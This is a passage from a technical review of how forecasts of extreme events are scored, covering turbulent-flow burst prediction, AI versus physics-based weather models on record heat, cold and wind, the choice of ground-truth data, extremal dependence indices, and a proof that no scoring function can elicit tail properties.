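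The task was to forecast the smoothed drag on a wing section from 50 pressure sensors, up to 10.5 time units ahead, for event rates from 1% to 25%. Three methods predicted future drag directly from past measurements, using either the raw pressures or one of two compressed descriptions of the flow, built from fixed spatial patterns or learned by a neural network. Three others learned how the same quantities change over time, predicted their future values, and then computed the drag.

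Two of the methods that ran forward in time, those using the pressures and the learned description, did best on both F1 and α(ω) at nearly every lead time and event rate. The differences between the six methods were largely the same on the two measures. These results fit the explanation, but they aren't a controlled test, because the methods differed in how they used the data and all of them trained on squared error. For the direct methods, Rudy and Sapsis also tried losses designed for extremes but found they made a negligible difference.

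The results for the third method that ran forward in time, which used the fixed patterns, show how much the choice of event rate can matter. This method beat the direct methods on the rarer events at intermediate lead times, but did worse on the more common events at longer lead times.

### When one forecast has better information

Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis also studied Kolmogorov flow at the same Reynolds number, but compared inputs instead of losses. Their proposed input is the growth rate of small disturbances to the flow over the previous 5 time units, together with how fast that rate is changing. Such growth tends to precede a burst. They compared this input with a single Fourier coefficient whose magnitude falls before a burst. Earlier studies had used that coefficient to forecast less than 5 time units ahead.

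They simulated the flow for 30,000 time units, trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. They counted any dissipation more than two standard deviations above the mean as an event. Their training loss was also output-weighted, but it used the absolute error instead of the squared error.

Besides F1, precision-recall area, α* and D, they compared the number of distinct peaks above the threshold in the forecast with the number in the truth. This avoids counting one burst many times. Their data had ten points per time unit, so a burst that stayed above the threshold for 2 time units would count as 20 extreme cases but only one peak. Like D, the peak count does not measure whether the forecast gets the timing right.

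All the scores fell as the lead time grew from 2 to 15 time units. The growth-rate forecasts stayed ahead on F1, precision-recall area, α* and peak count throughout. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis present these scores as curves and describe the changes as follows:

| Lead time | Growth-rate input | Fourier input |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | F1 and precision-recall area close to their best possible values | Clearly lower, with the widest gap at these lead times |
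| 10 | Peaks match the bursts closely in timing, size and frequency | Peaks match only in part |
| 10 to 12 | Upper tail still accurate | Tail too thin, with a sharp rise in D |
| 15 | Most large bursts forecast, with somewhat more false positives | Timing largely lost and fluctuations too large |

The measures agree here, as expected when one forecast contains more information than the other and the training loss is the same. In the Gaussian example, at an event rate of 5%, an ideal output-weighted forecast issues 1.9 times as many warnings as there are events when its correlation is 0.8, and 4.1 times as many when it is 0.5. Better information improves the ranking and brings the scale closer to the truth, so it helps on every measure. The measures conflict when a change improves either the ranking or the scale at the expense of the other, as the special losses did on the cylinder.

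The Fourier forecasts at long lead times also show why the tail should be checked separately. Their fluctuations were too large, yet they put too little probability on the highest values because they put too much on moderately high ones. Someone comparing only variances could have missed the shortage of extremes.

Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis used precision-recall area to choose the network's settings and how far back its input data went, so that score partly reflects tuning and may overstate the advantage. The peak counts and D are useful checks because they did not guide the choice.

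### Bursts that differ in how predictable they are

A single score also averages over bursts that differ in how far ahead any forecaster could predict them. *Large-scale circulation patterns rule the predictability of extreme events* describes millions of simulations of Kolmogorov flow, started from slightly different states. Some bursts of dissipation were predictable more than a few Lyapunov times ahead, while others were not. One Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow 2.7-fold. The two kinds of burst developed from distinctly different large-scale patterns in the flow. Vela-Martín and Avila (2024), in *Large-scale patterns set the predictability limit of extreme events in Kolmogorov flow*, also trace the limit of predictability to such patterns.

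This makes a recall of 50% hard to interpret. It could be close to the best possible if half of the bursts come from the unpredictable pattern, or poor if nearly all come from the predictable one. An evaluator can tell which is true by scoring the forecasts separately for each pattern. This doesn't recreate the forecaster's dilemma as long as the evaluator sorts cases by the state of the flow when the forecast was made, not by what happened later.

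Some systems may allow perfect warnings. *Precursors of extreme events and critical transitions* (Consonni, 2026) derives two warning signals from a theory of how extreme events develop and reports 100% precision and recall in numerical tests on low- and higher-dimensional systems. A warning threshold with that result separates every event from every non-event, so F1 at that threshold and the precision-recall area both equal 1. Neither score measures whether the signal also indicates how large an event will be, since a signal that takes only the values 0 and 1 could score 1 on both.

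Users also care how early a warning comes. *Extreme Event Precursor Prediction in Turbulent Dynamical Systems via CNN-Augmented Recurrence Analysis* (Agarwal and Mohamad, 2025) reports warning time as well as detection and success rates for three systems, including Kolmogorov flow. F1 and α(ω) account for timing only through the lead time the evaluator fixes beforehand. If a warning can come at any time before a burst, a model that always warns just before the burst may have the same F1 as one that warns much earlier.

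F1 and α(ω) are of no use for long, free-running simulations, so only measures of frequency remain. Thiel and colleagues study such simulations of a simplified atmospheric flow. They warn that comparing densities of the area where the flow exceeds a high threshold can become unstable, because that area is often zero. For this quantity, they instead compare how often and how widely the flow exceeds each of three high thresholds, and average the errors.

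## Evidence from AI and physics-based weather forecasts

The four views also differ in which cases they count. Averaging a model's errors over only the extremes that occurred leaves out every false alarm. An evaluator who scores all cases has to decide how heavily to weight false alarms relative to misses. F1 counts each false alarm and each miss once in its denominator, while the threshold-weighted squared error can penalize a false alarm three times as much as a miss. Much of the dispute over whether AI weather models can forecast extremes results from different choices about which cases to count and how to weight them.

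### Three conflicting verdicts

AI weather models are usually compared with HRES, the physics-based, high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Forecasts are usually scored against gridded estimates that combine observations with a weather model. One is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which most AI models train on. Another is the HRES analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts.

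In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES on heat, cold and wind records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and that their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Earlier, in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) found that AI models were marginally better than numerical models on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

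Both papers relied mainly on errors averaged over the extremes that occurred, so this measure alone can't explain why they disagree. The rarity of the events may explain part of the disagreement. The table shows mean squared errors for two invented forecasts of a normally distributed quantity. One forecast is the conditional mean and has a correlation of 0.90 with the truth. The other varies as much as the truth but is slightly less informative, with a correlation of 0.87. These are new calculations, not results from weather models.

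| Forecast | Top 5% of outcomes | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean, correlation 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Realistic variability, correlation 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The conditional mean is marginally better on the top 5% and clearly worse on the top 0.1%. It has less random error, but on average it falls short of an outcome by 19% of that outcome's distance from the mean, compared with 13% for the other forecast. This shortfall matters more as outcomes become more extreme. Records are much rarer than the top 5%, and in 2020 heat records made up about 0.17% of the land cases that Van Velthoven and colleagues took from ERA5. The two papers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

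In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert and colleagues evaluated forecasts for 2020 with a threshold-weighted potential CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose. At the 99th percentile, FuXi scored best in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%.

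This is good evidence that AI forecasts contain at least as much information about moderately rare events as physics-based forecasts do. The evidence is weaker for records, because the recalibration uses the test data separately at each location. Only about a third of locations had any monthly heat record in 2020, and those averaged three each, often perhaps from a single heatwave. The same recalibration couldn't usefully forecast new records. It assigns probability only to values in its training data, so if that data is part of the archive that defines the record, every forecast gives a new record zero probability. A weather service would need a method that also assigns probability to values more extreme than any in the training data.

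### One set of forecasts, several winners

Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the paper that favoured physics-based models, later worked with Biegert and colleagues to test why the conclusions differ. Their paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applies several measures to the same forecasts. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora at 708 start times in 2022, for lead times of one to ten days. All four models started from the same analyses, which were also used as the true values. The main results cover land outside Antarctica.

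| Measure | Cases counted | Which model did best |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | All | HRES by a small margin at one day; later Aurora for temperature, and GraphCast for wind beyond a week |
| Outcome-weighted squared error | Records that occurred | HRES for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | All, after recalibration | HRES at short lead times; Aurora for heat at ten days; Aurora and GraphCast ahead of HRES for cold at medium to long lead times |
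| Threshold-weighted squared error | All | Aurora in general, with HRES far behind at longer lead times |

Pangu-Weather's ranking depended strongly on the measure. It generally performed worst on the records that occurred, but at longer lead times it often beat both HRES and GraphCast on threshold-weighted squared error.

The counts behind these rankings explain most of the differences. The next table combines all lead times, and its F1 column is a new calculation from the published rates.

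| Record | Model | Records missed | Warnings that were false | Frequency bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
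| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

HRES has the highest F1 for all three types of record, although its lead over Aurora is small for heat. Aurora's warnings are the most reliable in every case, but it issues so few that its F1 for wind could not exceed 0.27 even if every warning were right.

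#### The price of a false alarm

For every 100 heat records, HRES correctly forecasts 53 and issues 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecasts 27 and issues 11 false alarms. HRES therefore gets 26 more hits but issues 88 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra hit. A user who acts on the forecasts as issued is better off with HRES if one miss is worse than 3.3 false alarms, and with Aurora otherwise. In the cost-loss model, HRES suits users whose cost-loss ratio is below 0.23. For cold and wind records, HRES issues about two extra false alarms per extra hit, which raises the threshold to 0.33.

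Every ratio that Richardson collected from real decisions was 0.125 or lower. Users with such ratios would do better with HRES than with Aurora if they had to follow one of the raw forecasts. The threshold-weighted squared error ranks Aurora first because it weights false alarms and misses very differently from these users. For heat records, false alarms make up 86% of the HRES score on this measure, while misses make up 58% of Aurora's. GraphCast's score is 59% false alarms and 28% misses.

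A user who can lower Aurora's warning threshold might not have to choose HRES. Aurora would match HRES on heat records if it issued as many warnings as HRES and at least 23% of the added warnings were correct. We can't tell from the counts at one threshold whether that many would be correct.

#### Similar information, different calibration

Biegert and colleagues found that all four models had similar discrimination on the threshold-weighted squared error, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the differences came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES.

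A single realistic simulation should show this rise. In the Gaussian example, the realistic forecast's miscalibration under the ordinary squared error is (1 − ρ)², which grows from 0.0025 when the correlation ρ is 0.95 to 0.25 when ρ is 0.5. HRES likewise still forecasts full-strength heatwaves ten days ahead, when it can no longer place them accurately.

The finding of similar discrimination should be interpreted more cautiously at long lead times, because models that differ in their ability to rank cases could still score similarly on this component. Forecasts contribute to discrimination only when their recalibrated mean exceeds the record. At a correlation of 0.5 and an event rate of 1%, the conditional mean almost never reaches the event threshold, so discrimination is close to zero. Yet issuing warnings for the top 1% of those forecasts would catch about 13% of the events, 13 times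 as many as by chance. The threshold-weighted potential CRPS doesn't have this limitation, and the models do differ on it, but by less than on the other two extreme-event scores.

The results also depend on the region. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, the frequency bias of HRES for heat records fell from 1.52 to 0.36. Aurora then had the lower outcome-weighted error for heat at every lead time, so HRES is not better everywhere on the records that occurred. For wind records, F1 calculated from the global counts is 0.54 for HRES and 0.51 for Aurora, compared with 0.38 and 0.17 over land.

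### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, while the AI models in the comparisons so far mostly forecast an average. Comparing ensembles avoids this mismatch. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, and the share of them above a threshold gives the probability of an event. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of its GenCast model. The paper also tests a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, since weather services rarely publish raw forecasts.

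One of their measures was the occurrence ratio, defined here as the average forecast probability of an event divided by the share of cases in which the event occurred. It is the equivalent of frequency bias for probabilities instead of warnings. Wessel and colleagues report the inverse, so the table shows the reciprocals of their values. The results are for heat records over land in 2022, and the improvement in the Brier score is relative to the raw ECMWF ensemble three days ahead.

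| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records above every member | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 1.03 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 1.05 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.39 |
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% | 0.68 |

The third column gives the range over lead times from 12 hours to five days. It covers only records that occurred, and on this measure the corrected ECMWF ensemble does about as well as the AI systems. But that ensemble assigns too much probability to records, which improves its result here while worsening its Brier score. The AI ensembles do well on both measures.

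During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble had forecast 36 and 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to values near the one that occurred. In Brussels, however, the AI ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high and corrected this only at shorter lead times.

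Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) on heat, cold and wind, also over land in 2022. They first set the threshold at the highest or lowest ERA5 value for the month between 1979 and 2021. They then moved it further out in steps based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. The table gives the range of improvement over the ECMWF ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS, with ERA5 as the truth.

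| Event | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Heat two standard deviations beyond the record | 55–62% | 26–46% |
| Cold record | 34–41% | 9–17% |

For wind records two days ahead, three of the AI systems were 16% to 19% better than the ECMWF ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were better on wind records even though their ordinary CRPS for wind was almost a fifth worse.

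#### Where the improvement comes from

Van Velthoven and colleagues split the improvement into two parts, one from records that occurred and one from cases with no record. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases with no record, and its penalty on records that occurred was almost the same as the ECMWF ensemble's. For the other three AI systems, cases with no record accounted for 54% to 58% of the improvement.

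WeatherNext 2's full-distribution score was 3% worse than the ECMWF ensemble's on only the heat records that occurred. For heat two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse on the events that occurred but 61% better on the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases.

Predicting fewer records that don't occur is still a real improvement for anyone who has to act on a forecast. But the overall score doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 is better at forecasting a heat record that is about to happen. Because of the forecaster's dilemma, its worse result on the events that occurred doesn't show that it is worse at this either.

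The ECMWF ensemble predicted too many of the most extreme heat events. In two-day forecasts of heat two standard deviations beyond the record, its occurrence ratio was 8.3, compared with 2.5 for GenCast-mini, 2.2 for U-Cast, 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen. All four AI systems beat the ECMWF ensemble, although two gave these events more than twice the right probability and the other two gave them about a third too little. A ratio near 1 would not prove that a forecast is calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

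The cold results are more favourable to the AI systems. For cold two standard deviations beyond the record, all four had a lower penalty than the ECMWF ensemble on the events that occurred, so they gave more useful warning of those events. WeatherNext 2's average penalty on them was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the ECMWF ensemble.

### The choice of truth

All these scores depend on the data used as ground truth, and the two usual choices, ERA5 and the HRES analysis, often differ on whether a record was broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the two for heat records over land in 2020. ERA5 contained 7,754 cases above the previous ERA5 record and the HRES analysis contained 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both. Treating one data set as a forecast of the other gives an F1 of 0.43.

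They then scored four models' forecasts of records two days ahead against each data set. The table gives F1 at matched thresholds.

| Record | Data used as truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Cold | HRES analysis | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
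| Wind | ERA5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

For heat and cold, changing the dataset used as truth moves HRES from the worst model to the best. For heat, the two-day forecasts from all three AI models are also closer to ERA5 than the HRES analysis for the same time is. The difference between the two datasets is therefore as large as the forecast errors being compared.

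The choice of which cases count as records doesn't fully explain the reversal. For the same ERA5 heat records, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the typical error of HRES was 2.3 degrees when measured against ERA5 and 0.9 degrees against the HRES analysis, while GraphCast's was 1.4 degrees against both. The reversal for heat also remained among cases where HRES and an AI model had both forecast a record, so choosing the events in hindsight can't explain it.

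For wind, by contrast, HRES had the smallest errors on the records that occurred, at every lead time and whichever data set defined the records or measured the errors. This is the physics-based model's most robust advantage in these comparisons, but it depends on selecting records that occurred. When HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against the HRES analysis were mixed.

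#### Why the data sets disagree

ECMWF produces ERA5 with one fixed version of its weather model on a grid of about 31 km. The HRES analysis for 2022 came from a much newer version at about 9 km, so it shows mountains and coasts in more detail. Both comparisons take the record from ERA5, so a place where the HRES analysis is usually warmer than ERA5 will seem to break heat records even in normal weather. Over tropical oceans, the highest monthly temperatures in the HRES analysis are about one standard deviation above those in ERA5. This may partly explain why the global and land-only results for heat differ so much in the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, which also used ERA5 records and HRES analyses.

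Models tend to score best against the data they were trained on. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts against the HRES analysis instead of ERA5, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 had an ordinary CRPS 43% to 61% worse than the ECMWF ensemble's for temperature two days ahead. WeatherNext 2, which was fine-tuned on HRES analyses, was 31% better. On heat records, the three ERA5-trained systems generally lost their advantage at the record itself but mostly regained it further beyond the record.

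Wessel and colleagues also found that the ranking of models depended on the dataset used to score them. Their two AI ensembles had been fine-tuned on the HRES analysis and clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble when scored against it. When scored against ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead, but the AI ensembles were better 12 hours later, when it is daytime over most land. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did worst of all the models against the HRES analysis but clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble against ERA5.

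#### Readings from weather stations

Thermometer readings from weather stations provide a more independent test, because neither AI system trained directly on them. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations and defined record temperatures from each station's own history.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 72 hours ahead | 10% | 7% |
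| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 84 hours ahead | 19% | 16% |

Between 50% and 52% of heat records at stations exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the raw ECMWF ensemble. The AI ensembles' advantage is smaller here than when forecasts are compared with the HRES analysis, but it is still the best evidence that these two AI systems forecast record heat in 2022 better than the raw ECMWF ensemble. The stations are only a partly independent check, because both gridded data sets also use their readings. The result covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since raised the resolution of its ensemble.

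### Heavy rain and the size of the target

Rainfall varies more sharply from place to place than temperature does, so a forecast can predict a real storm but put it in the wrong town. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, tested how much this affects comparisons between models. They used 973 forecasts for the United States between January 2022 and August 2024 to compare a version of GraphCast on a 0.25-degree grid (roughly 25 km) with HRRR, a physics-based model on a 3 km grid. They scored six-hour rainfall at weather stations with the threshold-weighted CRPS, counting only levels above the local 99th percentile.

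When only the forecast at the station was used, GraphCast scored better than HRRR at every lead time up to 48 hours. All the HRRR values in an area of about 21 by 27 km around the station were then treated as equally likely and compared with the one GraphCast value covering about the same area. With this method, HRRR scored better at short lead times, but not at longer ones. The same happened when the area was 63 by 81 km for both models. Widening the area probably helped HRRR more because it reduced the double penalty for misplaced storms.

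HRRR forecast heavy rain about as often as the stations recorded it, while GraphCast forecast it much too rarely. An evaluator who compared output densities would have chosen HRRR. GraphCast's coarser grid explains only part of its shortfall, since averaging HRRR over a similar area reduced HRRR's heavy rain by much less than that shortfall.

After Loveday and Hertneky corrected both models' usual errors, HRRR was better at separating extreme rain from ordinary conditions six hours ahead. Its advantage shrank at longer lead times, and in the comparison over larger areas GraphCast was slightly ahead from 24 hours onwards, but not significantly so in statistical terms. These results are compatible with the ones for heat because they come from different models and much shorter periods. The size of the target area also affects the result as much as the choice of score does.

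### Forecasting beyond past records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded more broadly that AI models are structurally limited in how well they can forecast conditions more extreme than those in their training data. Part of their evidence was that the AI models fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record.

Van Velthoven and colleagues show that a perfect forecast of the mean would do the same. Let μ be the mean of all the outcomes Y that could follow from what a forecaster knows. The average error on outcomes above a threshold u is

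μ − E[Y | Y > u].

This is negative whenever outcomes both above and below u are possible. Raising u removes the lowest remaining outcomes, which can only increase the average of the rest, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. The conditional mean with a correlation of 0.90 in the first table has no upper limit, but its average shortfall still grows from 0.39 standard deviations on the top 5% of outcomes to 0.64 on the top 0.1%.

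Averaging lowers the peaks in physics-based forecasts as well as AI ones. HRES and the ECMWF ensemble come from the same weather model, but Wessel and colleagues found that HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record heat cases. Among the ensemble means, the typical error on heat records was 1.4 to 2.9 degrees for the AI systems and 2.8 to 4.1 degrees for ECMWF.

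Developers can also recover extremes from AI models trained on squared error. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble from 29 separately trained copies of such a model, starting each from slightly altered conditions. Individual forecasts kept their fine detail as the lead time grew, and an index measuring how unusual the forecast weather was produced similar results for this ensemble and the ECMWF ensemble.

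So underprediction by models that forecast the mean is poor evidence that AI can't predict events beyond past records, and the results for AI ensembles are evidence against a general failure to do so. But those results don't rule out failure on more extreme events. In the 2022 ERA5 data, only 28 combinations of place and time had heat more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the AI systems' large advantage on these extremes arose because the ECMWF ensemble predicted far too many of them, and that overprediction may partly reflect the ensemble's mismatch with ERA5.

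A local record also isn't necessarily outside the range of a global model's training data. The United Kingdom's first 40-degree day, in July 2022, broke the national record, but many other places had already been that hot. To test whether a model can forecast conditions absent from its training data, researchers can remove similar events from every region in the data and retrain the model. Wessel and colleagues recommend doing this alongside scoring.

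## What can be measured when events become very rare

The four approaches also differ in how far into the tail they can evaluate predictions. An engineer who compares output densities wants the probability of a flood that may never have happened. Precision, recall and F1 depend on counting events, so they become unusable near the highest levels in the test data. A tail-weighted score can be computed for any threshold, even one above every outcome in the data, but the result may provide no evidence about extremes.

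### Scores that shrink towards zero

Many scores get worse as events become rarer, even when the model stays the same. The table assumes that truth and forecast are jointly normal. It uses own-quantile thresholds, which make precision, recall and F1 equal, and gives their common value. All Gaussian numbers in this section, including those in the table, are new calculations.

| Correlation ρ | Event rate 5% | Event rate 1% | Event rate 0.1% |
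|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The chance that one standard normal variable exceeds a high level a falls roughly as e^(−a²/2). The chance that truth and forecast both exceed it falls roughly as e^(−a²/(1+ρ)), which is about ω^(2/(1+ρ)). Dividing by ω gives

recall ≈ ω^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

With ρ = 0.8, the exponent is 1/9. The approximation leaves out factors that change slowly with a, so the true decline is somewhat steeper. When the event rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the formula predicts a 23% drop in recall, and the actual drop is 30%.

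An F1 of 0.26 for one-in-a-thousand storms can therefore reflect the same skill as an F1 of 0.50 for one-in-twenty storms. But F1 doesn't always fall as events become rarer. If every burst in a flow has a visible precursor, as in a system with two well-separated populations, recall can stay high however rare the bursts are.

### Extremal dependence indices

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The Extreme Dependency Score*, proposed measuring how quickly the hits disappear instead of how many are left. Their score is

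EDS = 2 ln ω / ln(ω × recall) − 1,

where ω × recall is the share of all cases that are hits. A perfect forecast scores 1. Random warnings issued as often as events occur have a recall of ω and score 0.

False alarms don't appear in this formula, so a forecaster who always warns has a recall of 1 and a perfect score. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, replaced the event rate with the false-positive rate (FPR):

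EDI = (ln FPR − ln recall) / (ln FPR + ln recall).

They also proposed a symmetric version, which doesn't change if events and non-events swap roles:

SEDI = [ln FPR − ln recall − ln(1 − FPR) + ln(1 − recall)] / [ln FPR + ln recall + ln(1 − FPR) + ln(1 − recall)].

For the Gaussian forecast with a correlation of 0.8 and own-quantile thresholds, these indices barely move while F1 and the critical success index (CSI) fall by about half:

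| Event rate | F1 | CSI | EDS | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

As events become ever rarer, all three indices approach 0.8, the correlation itself, but very slowly.

Developers of AI weather models have adopted SEDI for this reason. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), which describes a model for forecasting extreme rain and wind, uses it because CSI tends towards zero for extremes. *PARDIG* (2026), which estimates rainfall from satellite observations, reports high SEDI at thresholds up to 25 mm an hour and also gives the frequency bias.

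The EDI can stay steady as events become rarer even if the warnings become less useful. At an event rate of 0.1% the EDI is 0.69, yet about three warnings in four are false. The EDI measures how strongly forecasts are associated with outcomes, so a user deciding whether to act still needs precision and recall.

The indices also require the number of warnings to equal the number of events. The next table uses the damped Gaussian forecast at an event rate of 1% and changes only the warning threshold.

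| Warning rule | Frequency bias | Recall | Warnings that are false | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched thresholds | 0.18 | 0.12 | 36% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Own-quantile thresholds | 1.0 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Warn when the chance exceeds 5% | 4.7 | 0.76 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Warn in 20% of cases | 20 | 0.98 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

A forecaster could raise the EDI from 0.55 to 0.97 just by warning more often. Ferro and Stephenson advise calibrating forecasts before computing the indices, and Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) give the same advice for their own method in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*. Using own-quantile thresholds is a simple way to follow this advice. An evaluator who computes SEDI at matched thresholds should at least report the frequency bias too, because a higher SEDI may only reflect more warnings.

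### Rarer events can look more predictable

Some measures improve as events become rarer. Bódai (2014), in *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, studied a simple model of the global atmospheric circulation that Edward Lorenz published in 1984. He estimated from long simulated records how likely each state was to lead to an exceedance, and issued a warning when that likelihood was high enough. His measure of skill was the shortest distance between the ROC curve and the corner of the plot where a perfect forecast lies:

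distance = min √(FPR² + (1 − recall)²),

with the minimum taken over all warning thresholds. Higher event thresholds gave shorter distances, so the rarer events looked more predictable.

The Gaussian forecast with a correlation of 0.8 behaves similarly. Its distance is 0.20 at an event rate of 5%, 0.13 at 1% and 0.07 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the closest point on the curve has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but it still produces about 54 false alarms for every event. The distance gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of misses, although non-events outnumber events by 999 to 1.

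As events become rarer, the same forecast's F1 falls, its EDI stays almost level and its distance to the corner improves. A claim that extremes are easier or harder to predict than ordinary events therefore means little unless the index is specified.

Bódai uses a similar point to explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Using ROC curves, Hallerberg and Kantz had found that stronger events were easier to predict in simple random processes. Sterk and colleagues had found no general rule, but they had measured predictability differently, by how fast small errors grow along the paths that lead to extremes. Bódai computed both quantities for his model and found that they did not correspond directly. He also suggests that errors in physics-based models could make extremes harder to forecast in practice, even in systems where they are inherently easier to predict.

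His own result held when he chose the best bin width for the histograms he used to estimate likelihoods, but it doesn't necessarily hold otherwise. He expects the pattern to be typical of chaotic systems but not universal.

### Tail properties that no score can elicit

An engineer extrapolating to floods larger than any on record cares about how quickly the tail decays, or whether the water level has an upper limit. A scoring function elicits a property if reporting its true value is the only way to get the best expected score. Squared error, for example, elicits the mean. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring function can elicit the standard descriptions of a tail.

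Their proof covers every max-functional, a property T that satisfies

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁))

for all distributions F₀ and F₁ and every λ between 0 and 1. The upper limit of a distribution is one. If a surge can reach 3 metres without a hurricane and 5 metres with one, the overall limit is 5 metres, whether hurricanes arrive every year or once in ten thousand years. The extreme value index of heavy-tailed distributions, which describes how slowly the tail decays, is another, since the heaviest component always dominates far enough out.

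The proof is short. Suppose that a scoring function S does elicit T. Take two distributions with different values, T(F₀) = x₀ and T(F₁) = x₁, and let F_λ be their mixture. Write S̄(x, F) for the expected penalty for reporting x when outcomes follow F. Expected penalties are averages, so they mix in the same proportions as the distributions:

S̄(x₀, F_λ) − S̄(x₁, F_λ) = λ[S̄(x₀, F₁) − S̄(x₁, F₁)] + (1 − λ)[S̄(x₀, F₀) − S̄(x₁, F₀)].

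The bracket multiplied by λ is positive because x₁ is the right report for F₁, and the bracket multiplied by 1 − λ is negative because x₀ is the right report for F₀. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the whole expression increases linearly from a negative value to a positive one, so it is zero at some λ in between, where x₀ and x₁ have the same expected penalty. But T(F_λ) must be either x₀ or x₁, and S must give the true value a strictly lower expected penalty than the false one, so S cannot exist.

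The true value jumps as soon as the mixture contains any of the heavier tail, but an expected score can only change gradually.

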